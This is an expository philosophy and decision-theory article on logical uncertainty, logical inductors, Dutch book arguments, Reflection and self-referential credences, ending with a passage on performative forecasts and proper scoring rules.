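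Suppose that, for infinitely many n, the nth claim sells for less than 0.9 on day n. A trader can buy one cheap ticket, hold it until the claim is proved, and then buy the next. It gains more than 0.1 each time and never risks more than 0.9. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price must eventually stay at or above 0.9. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 1, no matter how much later the claim is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

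Logical inductors can also learn that two claims exclude each other before either is decided. Each input n gives two such claims, "the output is 0" and "the output is 1". On day n, before anyone has finished running the program, the agent might price them at 0.7 and 0.6. A trader could then sell one ticket on each for a total of 1.30.

| Output on input n | Trader pays out | Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
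| 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | +1.30 |
| Both 0 and 1, until a proof rules this out | 2 | −0.70 |

The trader doesn't need to know what the program will output. It waits until the process rules out the last row, which leaves it at least 0.30 ahead, and then sells another overpriced pair. If the two prices exceeded 1 by some fixed margin infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. So for large n, the nth pair of prices must total at most about 1 by day n, even if the run on input n won't finish for centuries. If we include "the output is 2", the three prices must total almost exactly 1, because a trader could profit by buying all three tickets whenever they cost less.

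The result extends to any linear relation between truth values that an efficient program can list. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and it's hard to tell which three, the seven prices will still eventually total about 3. New evidence about one sentence can change its price, but the total stays roughly the same.

### A remote digit of pi

Savage's bettor had a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a remote digit. Logical induction requires nearly the same credences, as long as efficient traders can't predict the digits.

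In one example, the nth claim is "digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual form, Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The claim is short because Ack(n, n) is left uncalculated, so the agent can price it on day n, but nobody can calculate the digit by then.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of such claims pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if, for every efficient rule that picks out infinitely many of them, 10 per cent of the claims picked are true in the long run. These rules include ones that use the market's own prices. They prove that the price of the nth claim on day n then approaches 0.1.

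If the price kept falling to 0.07, a trader could buy tickets whenever it did. Buying at a low price is itself a rule for picking out claims, so about 10 per cent of the tickets would eventually win. A thousand of them would cost 70 and pay about 100. To limit its risk, the trader must wait for earlier digits to be settled before buying too many more tickets. An early run of losses can cost it only a limited amount, because the share of winners has to return to 10 per cent. If the price kept rising to 0.13, the trader could sell tickets in the same way.

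The price of 0.1 is temporary, and moves to 0 or 1 once the process establishes the digit. The theorem also assumes that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved. Mathematicians haven't even proved that each digit from 0 to 9 appears a tenth of the time.

An agent can price random-looking claims correctly and still look badly calibrated. For example, one claim might be true if a certain remote digit of pi is even, the next ten might all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. An agent that can't predict the digits should give every claim a credence of 0.5, and a more general version of the theorem shows that a logical inductor learns to do so. But if a group of a billion claims turns out to be true, at least about nine-tenths of all the claims so far will be true, although the agent gave each of them 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues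 can therefore guarantee good calibration only under extra conditions. For example, if a logical inductor prices infinitely many claims in a sequence at about 0.8, and the share of them that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80 per cent.

### Learning from logical mistakes

Suppose an agent has measured two sides of a right-angled triangle but hasn't worked out the third, and a bookie who has worked it out wins money from the agent. Demski concludes more broadly that we could call this a Dutch book or say that the bookie has inside information, as with Hacking's binary product.

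Demski suggests that there may be no principled distinction between the two. On this view, an agent learns to avoid logical mistakes the same way it learns that the sun rises every morning. It may still accept a Dutch book, but it can lose only a limited amount before it learns better.

One reply is that this doesn't weaken the case for ordinary probabilities. An agent that can't calculate the third side can still spread its credence over the possible lengths, and if a bookie keeps winning, it can conclude that he knows more and stop betting with him. Demski accepts this and thinks it supports treating the two kinds of ignorance alike. The agent already knows not to bet with some bookies, and it learns to avoid others by losing money to them. The classical theory assumes that the agent knows the probability axioms from the start, which is reasonable if it has enough computing power to apply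 them.

Logical induction gives this idea a precise form, but the protection is weaker than "bounded loss" suggests. Each trader has its own limit, and these limits grow without bound along the list. An agent with a finite fortune could be ruined long before the hundredth trader reached its limit of 7.6 × 10³⁰. A logical inductor also can't refuse to deal with a trader that keeps winning, so it can defend itself only by changing its prices.

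### What can go wrong on a particular day

The credences of a logical inductor can be badly incoherent on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. They also describe a market whose prices don't yet reflect the meaning of "and" on day 17, so it prices "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01. The usual formula for conditional credence divides the first price by the second, which gives A a credence of 1,200 per cent given B. Their definition caps conditional credences at 1 to avoid such results.

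Any finite series of computable price lists, however absurd, could therefore be the beginning of a logical inductor, so the criterion is useless for judging an agent on a finite record. It is even more permissive than Personal Probabilism, which at least prohibits credences that conflict with what the agent has already ruled out.

Learning can also be extremely slow. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem in some series arrives on day 10ⁿ. A trader that buys one ticket at a time could buy the first on day 1 and wait until day 10 for its proof. It could then buy the tenth theorem's ticket and wait about 27 million years, until day ten billion, for that proof. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this kind of trader because it makes their proof simple, and they note that a cleverer one could exploit low prices sooner. But they offer no useful limit on how long convergence takes, and they describe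 the algorithm as impractical.

A bookie with more computing power can still win. If a logical inductor gives each value of a remote digit of pi a price of 0.1, a bookie who has calculated the digit can take 1.80 from it, just as he could from Savage's bettor. If he waits for a proof of each digit before betting on the next, he can repeat this forever and exploit the market in the technical sense. The market is still a logical inductor, because the criterion rules out exploitation only by efficiently computable traders, and he isn't one. The algorithm needs much more computing power than the traders it guards against, since it has to simulate more of them every day and then search for suitable prices. The algorithm therefore offers no security against an opponent as powerful as the agent.

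The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on. An agent that needs to know by tomorrow whether a bridge will hold can't direct it to the relevant calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues list efficient computation and attention to decision-relevant questions among the features of good reasoning, and acknowledge that their algorithm has neither.

### Patterns that aren't worth learning

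The criterion is too strict in some respects. The nth digit of pi takes only polynomial time to calculate, so an efficient program can list the true claims about the digits after the decimal point, such as "digit 1 is 1", "digit 2 is 4" and "digit 3 is 1". These claims are theorems, so the result about patterns applies, and a logical inductor must come to give the correct value of the nth digit a price close to 1 by day n. A sensible agent with limited time might prefer to leave the price of each possible value at 0.1 until it had a reason to calculate the digit. A logical inductor can't do this, because some trader on the list is calculating the digits.

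The series "the nth digit of 1/3 is 3" is different, because a short argument covers every digit at once. The criterion treats both series as patterns to learn. It does not distinguish a regularity that an agent could understand from a list of answers that somebody has to calculate one by one.

One response is to protect the agent against fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that limiting traders to polynomial time is a convenient choice, and that a stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to n², would produce inductors that are faster but less capable. This would demand less of the agent, but simple traders could still force it to track facts it has no use for.

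The order in which traders are listed is another arbitrary choice. Any computable ordering gives a logical inductor, but early traders have much more weight than late ones. Two agents with different orderings can disagree for a very long time about claims that will eventually be settled, and they may never agree about claims that won't be. The order therefore acts like a prior, and the criterion does little to determine which orders are reasonable.

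The algorithm also has difficulty with Glymour's puzzle about old evidence. A trader that joins on day 1,000 gets no credit for what it would have predicted before then. If its strategy reflected Einstein's theory of gravitation, it would earn nothing from the orbit of Mercury, which the market had already priced correctly, and could gain influence only through new predictions. Scientists do give more credit to predictions made in advance, but they also count a successful explanation of old evidence in a theory's favour. Garrabrant and colleagues list giving credit for explaining old evidence among the features good reasoning should have, and consider it unclear whether logical inductors have it.

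### Facts about the world and about other programs

An agent can use logical induction for what it observes as well as for what it calculates. If we add symbols to the language for a series of observations about which the theory implies nothing, the limiting prices give every finite series at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor would give it. That predictor is an ideal method that matches any computable predictor up to a constant amount of error, but no program can calculate its predictions exactly. Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence, with prices capped at 1, produces a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added.

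This comes close to what Putnam wanted from an inductive logic, the design for a "learning machine" (quoted by Mercier and colleagues). A trader can bet on one narrow subject and ignore the rest, whereas a hypothesis in ordinary Bayesian learning has to assign a probability to every possible observation.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction to predict the behaviour of other programs. He considers programs that can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It either finds a proof or doesn't, so it has no intermediate degrees of confidence. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

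This would give a program a graded credence when it has no proof, but the theorems don't guarantee a good price in a single encounter. They apply when a program faces an endless series of opponents whose behaviour follows a pattern that an efficient trader can find. If the program meets only one opponent and has to choose by day 23, any price is compatible with the criterion.

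## How credences may change through thinking alone

In 2013 the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, is still open, but Garrabrant and colleagues say Zhang's proof tempted them to raise their credence in it. Most people would think that sensible. Yet Zhang derived his result from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, without any new observation, and the standard rule for changing credences does not allow a change on that basis.

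Under the standard rule, conditioning, an agent that learns E replaces its credence in any claim H with its earlier conditional credence in H given E. As in Glymour's puzzle about old evidence, this changes nothing if E already had credence 1. If the second axiom covers all logical truths, a coherent agent gave Zhang's theorem credence 1 all along. It also gave credence 0 to any claim that mathematics refutes, so its credences conditional on such a claim are undefined.

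The agent does observe a 7 on the screen when its program finishes. But an agent that knows the program and sees every consequence of what it knows would already be certain what a working machine will display, so it could learn from the screen only whether the machine works.

Hacking's weaker axioms remove this obstacle. They permit a credence of 0.1 in each value of a remote digit of pi, so conditioning on the result of a calculation makes sense. But Hacking also noticed that the axioms only relate credences held at the same time, so they don't require an agent that learns E to adopt its old credences conditional on E as its new credences.

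### A Dutch book spread over two days

Paul Teller published David Lewis's betting argument for conditioning in 1973, crediting Lewis. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that a remote digit of pi is 7 and 0.5 that it is odd, so its credence in 7 given that the digit is odd is 0.2. Tomorrow the agent and a bookie will both learn from a short calculation whether the digit is odd. The agent's rule is to keep its credence in 7 at 0.1 if the digit is odd and lower it to 0 if the digit is even.

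Today the bookie sells the agent two tickets. The first is a ticket on 7 for 0.20, which he refunds if the digit is even. The second costs 0.05 and pays 0.10 if the digit is odd. If the digit turns out to be odd, he buys back the ticket on 7 tomorrow at the agent's new price of 0.10.

| Calculation shows | Agent's net on the ticket on 7 | Agent's net on the smaller ticket | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
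| Odd | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Even | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the rule had raised the credence in 7 to 0.3, the bookie would have bought the ticket on 7 today and sold it back tomorrow, while still selling the agent the smaller ticket. The agent would again have lost 0.05 either way. The bookie can exploit any new credence other than 0.2.

Hacking observed that the bookie has no guaranteed win unless he knows today how the agent will respond tomorrow. If he made the bets in the table and the agent unexpectedly moved to 0.3 on learning that the digit was odd, the agent would gain 0.15. Nor can he plan bets against a person who makes up her mind afresh each morning. Lewis's argument therefore supports one particular rule for agents that follow a settled rule, but it doesn't show that every agent must have one.

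A computer program has a rule for changing its credences whether or not anybody chose it. Someone with a copy of the code can enter "the digit is odd", read off the new price, and plan bets accordingly. But Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, argue that a Dutch book is evidence of incoherence only if the bookie has the same evidence and cognitive limits as the agent, so that the agent could have foreseen the loss. If running the copy takes a second, the agent could have run the same test on itself, and the bookie has found a fault in its reasoning. If the bookie has a faster computer and runs the copy through a year of calculation, he learns both the digit and the agent's future credence in it. He then wins in the same way as the bookie who multiplied the two binary numbers, which doesn't show a fault in the agent's reasoning.

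In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) rejects arguments of this kind altogether. He compares them to the case of a young Russian leftist who expects to be a rightist by 60. The young man gives $50,000 to left-wing causes, the old man gives $50,000 to right-wing ones, and the donations cancel out. At both ages he would prefer neither donation to both, yet each donation was reasonable by the standards of the man who made it. Hedden sees the two as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does what is best for himself and both end up worse off. He argues that an agent can decide only what to do now, so nobody can criticise it for a sequence of actions it never had the option of choosing.

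This objection is stronger against two-day books than against ordinary ones, because an agent that changes its price overnight may simply have changed its mind, while one that prices the same thing at 1.20 and at 1 on the same afternoon has contradicted itself. But the objection is weaker when the agent can control today how it will respond tomorrow. Hedden grants that a rational person who knows he can bind his later self would avoid such losses. An agent choosing which updating rule to install is in that position.

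### The average of tomorrow's credences

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used a Dutch book with bets placed over two days to argue for Reflection, the requirement that an agent's present credence equal the expected value of its future credence. His own version was stronger, requiring that an agent's present credence in a claim, conditional on its having credence r in that claim tomorrow, equal r.

Suppose the agent with credence 0.1 that the digit is 7 will compute the digit tomorrow. It expects to end up with credence 1 with probability 0.1 and credence 0 with probability 0.9, so its expected future credence is

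0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

If the agent will find out only whether the digit is odd, and plans to condition on the answer, its credence will become 0.2 or 0 with equal probability, which again averages 0.1. Reflection allows the agent to expect a large change, as long as the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

The bookie can easily exploit a drift in credence that the agent can foresee. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.1 today and will be 0.3 tomorrow whatever happens. The bookie buys a ticket from the agent today for 0.10 and sells it back tomorrow for 0.30. The agent loses 0.20, and nobody has to compute the digit.

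Zollman and Dorst study a less obvious drift. An agent has credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will become certain of it, but if it lands tails, her credence will stay at 0.5, so her expected future credence in heads is 0.75. The bookie buys a ticket on heads from her today for 0.50. If her price is still 0.50 tomorrow, he knows the coin landed tails and sells her two tickets on heads at that price. She loses 0.50 either way.

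Agents that calculate can easily make the mistake of ignoring failed searches. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that a large number has a factor in a certain range, and it plans to search for one by trying divisors. The search has a 60 per cent chance of finding the factor if there is one. If the search succeeds, the agent's credence rises to 1. If it fails, the agent may feel that it has learned nothing, but its credence should fall. Failure had a probability of 0.7, of which 0.2 came from cases where the factor exists, so the new credence should be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The average is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.29, which equals the starting credence of 0.5, as it should. An agent that ignores its failed searches will become more confident on average every time it thinks about a question.

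### Agents that are unsure of their own credences

The agent with the coin could apparently correct herself by noticing that she is still unsure and inferring that the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two ways she might fail to do this. An unstable agent always knows her own credences, but forgets what she knew about how she would respond to the coin. Today she is certain that if the coin lands heads, she will become certain of heads. If it lands tails, tomorrow she will no longer be certain that she would have responded that way. A non-introspective agent remembers how she responds, but doesn't know her own credence. After tails, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the coin landed heads and that she is certain it did.

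Whether these agents are incoherent depends on what the bookie may do.

| How the bookie trades | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees her posted prices, then chooses bets | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her own prices |
| Offers bets and reacts to her answers | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her own answers |
| Fixes every offer in advance | Sure loss | No sure loss |

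In the second form, the bookie buys ten tickets on heads today for 5.00 and offers to sell one back tomorrow for 0.99. Only an agent who is certain of heads will accept. If she refuses, he sells her twenty tickets for 10.00, and she has lost 5.00. A non-introspective agent can avoid this loss by inferring from her own refusal, as the bookie does, how the coin landed, but then her violation of Reflection ends. Zollman and Dorst conclude that if an agent is known to act reliably on her credences, such violations are either exploitable or short-lived.

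The third form of betting corresponds to a different standard, called Value. An agent values her future credences if, for every decision she might face, she expects her later self to do no worse than she would now. The non-introspective agent meets this standard, because after tails she is no worse informed than before, and after heads she knows the answer. She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the news of heads and staying at 0.5 in both cases, but she would then make worse decisions. If she can't learn from her own behaviour, violating Reflection seems the better choice.

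Lasting ignorance of this sort requires some noise between credence and action. Zollman and Dorst suggest a model from cognitive science in which an agent draws samples instead of calculating a probability exactly. An agent with an underlying credence of 0.6 might draw ten samples, find the claim true in seven, and bet as if its credence were 0.7. It couldn't tell from its bet which figure was correct. Such approximations are attractive to bounded agents because exact calculation takes a lot of computation, but they mean that a loss to a bookie may no longer be certain. An agent with credences of 0.75 in both heads and tails would sometimes refuse one of the bookie's two tickets, so it would lose on average but not every time. Zollman and Dorst leave open how to define a Dutch book for such an agent.

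### Probabilities that evolve, and rules for changing them

I. J. Good, the statistician who invented the Stooge, had argued since 1950 that probabilities can change through thought. He later called them evolving or dynamic probabilities, and his favourite example was chess. The rules determine whether perfect play from a given position wins for White, so a logically omniscient agent would give that claim a credence of 1 or 0. A player who examines more continuations might move from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.5 without learning anything new about the position on the board. In Good's scheme, the axioms constrain credences only through the logical relations that the agent has noticed so far. This allows the player's credence to change but does little to determine by how much.

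Pettigrew gives a more definite answer for agents whose credences fit their personally possible worlds. He distinguishes two kinds of logical learning. In the first, an agent learns that a sentence it already has a credence in is true, as when a tutor tells a student that Peirce's law is a tautology. Lewis's argument then applies with personally possible worlds in place of logically possible ones, and the agent should plan to condition. In the second, the agent rules out worlds by thinking but doesn't establish any sentence it had a credence in, so it has nothing to condition on.

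In Pettigrew's example of the second kind, an agent assigns credence 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to "A or B". It has not assigned a credence to "A and B", but it is about to draw up a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. To plan its response, it finds weights on its open worlds that reproduce its current credences. It then removes the worlds that the table rules out and rescales the remaining weights so they sum to 1.

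| World | Weight now | If both are true | If not both are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B true | 2/12 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 0 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 0 | 3/10 |

If the table shows that A and B are not both true, the new prices are 1/10 for A, 6/10 for B and 7/10 for "A or B". This procedure is called superconditioning. Pettigrew proves that an agent's present credences and its plan together allow a two-day Dutch book exactly when the plan is not a superconditioning rule. Superconditioning plans are also exactly the plans that no alternative beats for accuracy in every open world, when we add the inaccuracy before learning to the inaccuracy afterwards. They also satisfy Reflection. Here the agent's weights give probability 1/6 to both sentences being true, so its expected future price for A is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10, which equals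 its present price of 1/4.

The prices don't always determine the weights. If the agent had priced only A and B, the weight on both being true could be anything from 0 to 1/4. The agent could then plan to set any price for B from 5/9 to 2/3 after learning that A and B are not both true. The requirement rules out inconsistent plans but allows many consistent ones.

It also needs a list of the possible results in advance. That is reasonable for a truth table or a digit, but much of the value of thinking comes from ideas that nobody had listed. Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how reasoning eliminates worlds and describes only what should happen to the credences afterwards. In his model, learning always shrinks the set of open worlds, so an agent that ruled out the true answer through a multiplication error would need another rule to restore it.

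### How logical inductors regard their later prices

Logical inductors can recover from such mistakes because they can move a probability away from 0 or 1. They also satisfy a version of Reflection without listing the possible results. A logical inductor is a known algorithm, so the probability it will assign to a claim on a later day is a mathematical fact, and it can assign probabilities to statements about that fact as it does to other mathematical statements.

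The agent forms an expectation of a later price by averaging its prices for a series of claims, such as "the later price exceeds 0", "the later price exceeds 0.1" and so on up to "the later price exceeds 0.9". If it gives a 0.1 chance to the later price being 1 and a 0.9 chance to the later price being 0, each of the ten claims is priced at 0.1, so the average is also 0.1. On later days the agent uses more thresholds, which makes the average more precise.

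Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a logical inductor expects no net change in its prices. The result applies to any sequence of claims that an efficient program can list, with a later day, such as 2n or 10ⁿ, chosen for each day n. On day n, the inductor has a price for the nth claim and an expectation of that claim's price on the later day. The gap between the two approaches zero as n grows.

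A trader could profit from such a gap. Suppose a claim sells for 0.10 today, while the inductor's expectation of its later price is 0.15. The trader buys a ticket on the claim for 0.10 and sells, for 0.15, a bundle of tickets that will pay the claim's later price. On the later day, it sells its ticket at that day's price and owes the same amount on the bundle, so it keeps 0.05 whether the price has risen or fallen. If gaps of this size kept appearing, it could repeat the trade forever at limited risk, which no logical inductor allows.

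A stronger theorem, about self-trust, resembles van Fraassen's version of Reflection. Suppose that on day n the inductor estimates how likely a claim is, assuming that its own later price for the claim will be above 0.8. For large n, the estimate is at least about 0.8. The exact statement replaces the sharp cutoff at 0.8 with a gradual one, so a later price only slightly above 0.8 counts partially.

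Like the other guarantees of logical induction, both theorems describe the long run and imply nothing about any particular day. They also assume that the algorithm keeps running as written, which may not be true on a physical machine.

### When the later self knows less

Hedden notes that philosophers widely think Reflection has counterexamples. In one that William Talbott published in 1991, a man is certain that he had spaghetti for dinner but expects to have forgotten it a year later. That expectation shouldn't make him less confident tonight.

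A calculating agent can be in the same position. Suppose it has just computed that the digit is 7, but it knows that a scheduled deletion tonight will erase the result and return its credence in 7 to 0.1. Reflection would require a credence of 0.1 now, with the completed calculation still in memory. The foreseeable drop allows a two-day book, since a bookie can sell the agent a ticket for 1 today and buy it back for 0.10 tomorrow. The agent should write the digit down somewhere safe or decline to trade. Lowering today's credence would be a poor defence, because the agent would be giving up the correct answer while it still had it.

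Corruption raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent has credence 0.1 that the digit is 7 and will compute the digit tomorrow, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that makes the machine report 7 whatever the digit is. If the agent always believes the report, its credence in 7 will become 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. Its expected future credence is therefore also 0.19, but its present credence should still be 0.1. Given that it will be certain of 7 tomorrow, the probability today that the digit is 7 is only 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53.

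The agent can restore Reflection by planning to adopt a credence of 0.53, instead of 1, when the machine reports a 7. Its expected future credence is then 0.19 × 0.53, which is 0.1 again. This works only if the fault leaves the plan intact. If the fault also erases the agent's knowledge that the machine is unreliable, tomorrow's agent will have no reason to doubt a reported 7 and will be certain of it. Today's agent is then right not to defer to tomorrow's agent.

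## When a credence affects whether the claim is true

Alice wants a promotion, but her insecure boss will give it to her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at acting. So she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts this case from one Hilary Greaves published in 2013.

Let S be the claim that Alice will get the promotion. S resembles the sentence in the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true", because whatever Alice concludes about it counts against her conclusion. The problem also arises in arithmetic, where Gödel's technique can produce a sentence that is true exactly when a given program's credence in it is below 0.5. An agent could keep such sentences out of its language, but Campbell-Moore argues that the language would then be too weak to express many ordinary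 assertions and situations.

### No fixed price is safe

Suppose a bookie knows the boss's rule and can see Alice's price for a ticket on S.

| Alice's price | S | What the bookie does | Alice's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | True | Buys the ticket from her | 0.70 |
| 0.49 | True | Buys the ticket from her | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | False | Sells her the ticket | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | False | Sells her the ticket | 0.80 |

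A single ticket is enough to guarantee Alice a loss, and she loses at least 0.50 at any fixed price. If rationality required avoiding sure losses, Alice could not be rational, whatever she believed.

The classical theorems don't rule out this loss. Credences of 0.5 in S and 0.5 in not-S are coherent, and in the proof that coherent prices are safe, Alice's gains if S is true offset her losses if S is false. But S can't be true while her credence is 0.5, so she can never collect those gains.

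The bookie isn't using inside information either, since Alice knows the rule and can find out her own credence. But she can't use both facts and stay coherent. Suppose she is coherent and certain of both the rule and her own credences. If her credence in S is 0.5 or more, she is certain that S is false, so coherence requires her credence to be 0. If it is below 0.5, she is certain that S is true, so coherence requires it to be 1. A coherent agent that knows the rule must therefore be unsure or mistaken about its own credence in S, like Zollman and Dorst's non-introspective agent.

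Alice can still avoid losing money by separating her prices from her credences. If her credence is 0.5, S is false and the ticket is worthless, so she can safely price it at 0. Campbell-Moore recommends a solution of this kind, in which the agent does not use its credences as betting prices. It works for Alice because the boss reacts to her confidence, not her prices. The solution fails for a program whose only credences are the prices it posts, because posting a price of 0 would make the ticket worth 1.

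### Caie's case for incoherent credences

S also disrupts the accuracy argument for probabilism, which doesn't rely on bets. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S. According to the usual argument, she should replace these with coherent credences such as 0.25 and 0.75, which have a smaller squared error whether S is true or false.

| Credences in S and in not-S | Error if S is true | Error if S is false | Error if Alice holds them |
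| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two columns show Alice's errors if the truth of S stays fixed while her credences change. But if she lowers her credence in S from 0.5 to 0.25, S becomes true and her error rises from 0.25 to 1.125. In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), Michael Caie argued that she should care only about how accurate her credences would be if she adopted them, which the last column shows.

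By that standard, the best credences Alice can have are 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S. A credence of 0.5 in S is the lowest that makes S false, and it contributes an error of 0.25. Any lower credence makes S true and contributes more than 0.25. Her credence of 1 in not-S is correct and contributes no error. The best coherent pair is 0.5 in each, which has twice the error of Caie's pair, so Alice does better by violating the probability axioms.

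Caie's pair also lets Alice be certain, correctly, that her credence in S is at least 0.5 and that S is therefore false. However, she still gives S a credence of 0.5.

Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard has stranger consequences. In Alice's case, the boss reacts only to her credence in S, so she can minimise her error on "not not-S" by giving it credence 0, even though it is equivalent to S. Campbell-Moore also finds cases in which the standard requires negative credences, and others in which it prevents agents from knowing their own credences. In a 2015 reply to Caie, she argued that the failure of self-knowledge isn't due to probabilism.

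The option Caie's standard recommends also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Suppose a self-referential rule leaves an agent with two options. It can be wrong by 0.5 on each of two claims, or exactly right on one and wrong by 0.73 on the other. The first option has the lower total squared error, 0.50 compared with 0.53. The second has the lower total on the logarithmic measure, which is minus the logarithm of the credence given to the truth, at 1.31 compared with 1.39. A bookie who could trade one ticket on each claim would win 1.00 from the agent under the first option and only 0.73 under the second. So if we use squared error, an agent that follows Caie's standard can also lose more to a bookie than it has to.

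Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's change to the accuracy argument. She suggests that the agent should estimate the accuracy of other credences using its current ones. If Alice is coherent, has credence 0.5 in S, and doesn't know that this is her credence, she expects 0.5 to be the most accurate, so she keeps it. If she knows her credence, she sees that S is false and moves to 0. She then sees that S is true and moves to 1, which makes S false again. Campbell-Moore connects her suggestion with revision theories of the liar paradox. These theories replace one assignment of truth values with another in an endless series, and it is hard to identify any of the assignments as correct.

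Calibration, the match between credences and the share of claims that turn out true, gives no better guidance. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, discusses Caie's use of it in a related argument. She points out that an agent with a credence in only one claim is calibrated only if that credence is 0 or 1, which is too strict for somebody with a credence of 1/4 in a claim about a single playing card. Imagining many similar claims, about a quarter of which would be true, solves the problem for the card but not for Alice. If she had the same credence in a thousand claims like S, they would all be true when that credence was below 0.5 and all false otherwise.

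Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that an agent should suspend judgment about such a claim, which Bowen calls the Probabilistic Liar. But suspending judgment can also affect whether S is true. In Campbell-Moore's wording, Alice gets the promotion if and only if she does not have a credence of 0.5 or more. So if she has no credence in S, she gets the promotion. Once she notices this, she has conclusive evidence for S and can hardly go on suspending judgment.

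### Should credences be judged by what they bring about?

Caie judges the choice of a credence by its results, like the choice of an action. Greaves tests this approach on several cases. In her original version of Alice's story, the chance of promotion is 1 − x when Alice's credence is x, so a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces. That credence also has the lowest expected squared error.

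In another case, Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x, so every credence matches the chance it produces. The expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and zero at either extreme. Certainty is therefore most accurate, and certainty that he will fall is just as accurate as certainty that he will land safely.

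In Greaves's most difficult case for the approach, Emily is in a garden and can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out.

If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten children comes out with chance 0.5. Her best credence that each will come out is then 0.5, which gives a total expected squared error of 2.5. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, her squared error on that claim is 1, but all ten children come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total error is also 1. On a theory that judges credences by their overall effect on accuracy, she should therefore disbelieve what she sees. Greaves found that a theory based on what credences cause worked well in most of her cases, but that no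 theory she considered gave the intuitive verdict in cases like Emily's.

We could try to fix this by judging each credence only by its accuracy about its own claim. Emily would then believe that there is a child in front of her. But in Caie's case, Alice's best credences would still be 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S. These sum to more than 1, so the restriction would fix Emily's case without restoring probabilism.

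A more radical answer is that credences should respond to evidence and are not a means of producing accuracy. Emily's case is then easy, because her evidence shows that the child is there. *When Propriety Is Improper* (Blackwell and Drucker, 2017) argues that philosophers have combined two different projects under the name "epistemic decision theory", and that decision theory, properly understood, requires giving up Propriety. This widely held norm is usually understood to mean that a coherent agent expects its own credences to be the most accurate. The evidence-based answer seems right about Emily, but it leaves Alice's question open, because her evidence about S includes her own credence, and whichever credence she adopts, the evidence will support a different one.

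### Forecasts that change the odds

Most forecasts that affect events do so less abruptly than Alice's credence. For example, a published forecast of a bank run may lead some customers to withdraw their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies human experts and AI systems whose forecasts can influence the outcome.

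A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their actual credences, assuming the report has no effect on the outcome. Squared error, where a lower score is better, is proper in this sense. Suppose, though, that an event has chance 0.3 + 0.2p when the agent announces a probability of p. The announcement is self-confirming, or a fixed point, if

p = 0.3 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.375.

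The agent's expected squared error is

(0.3 + 0.2p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.2p)p² = 0.3 − 0.4p + 0.6p²,

which is lowest at p = 1/3. But when the agent announces 1/3, the chance is about 0.367, so the announcement is too low.

Splitting the expected error into two parts shows why the false report scores better. One part is the squared difference between the report and the event's chance. The other is the chance multiplied by one minus the chance, which measures how unpredictable the event is.

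| Report | Resulting chance | Error from misreporting | Error from unpredictability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.2344 | 0.2344 |
| 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.0011 | 0.2322 | 0.2333 |

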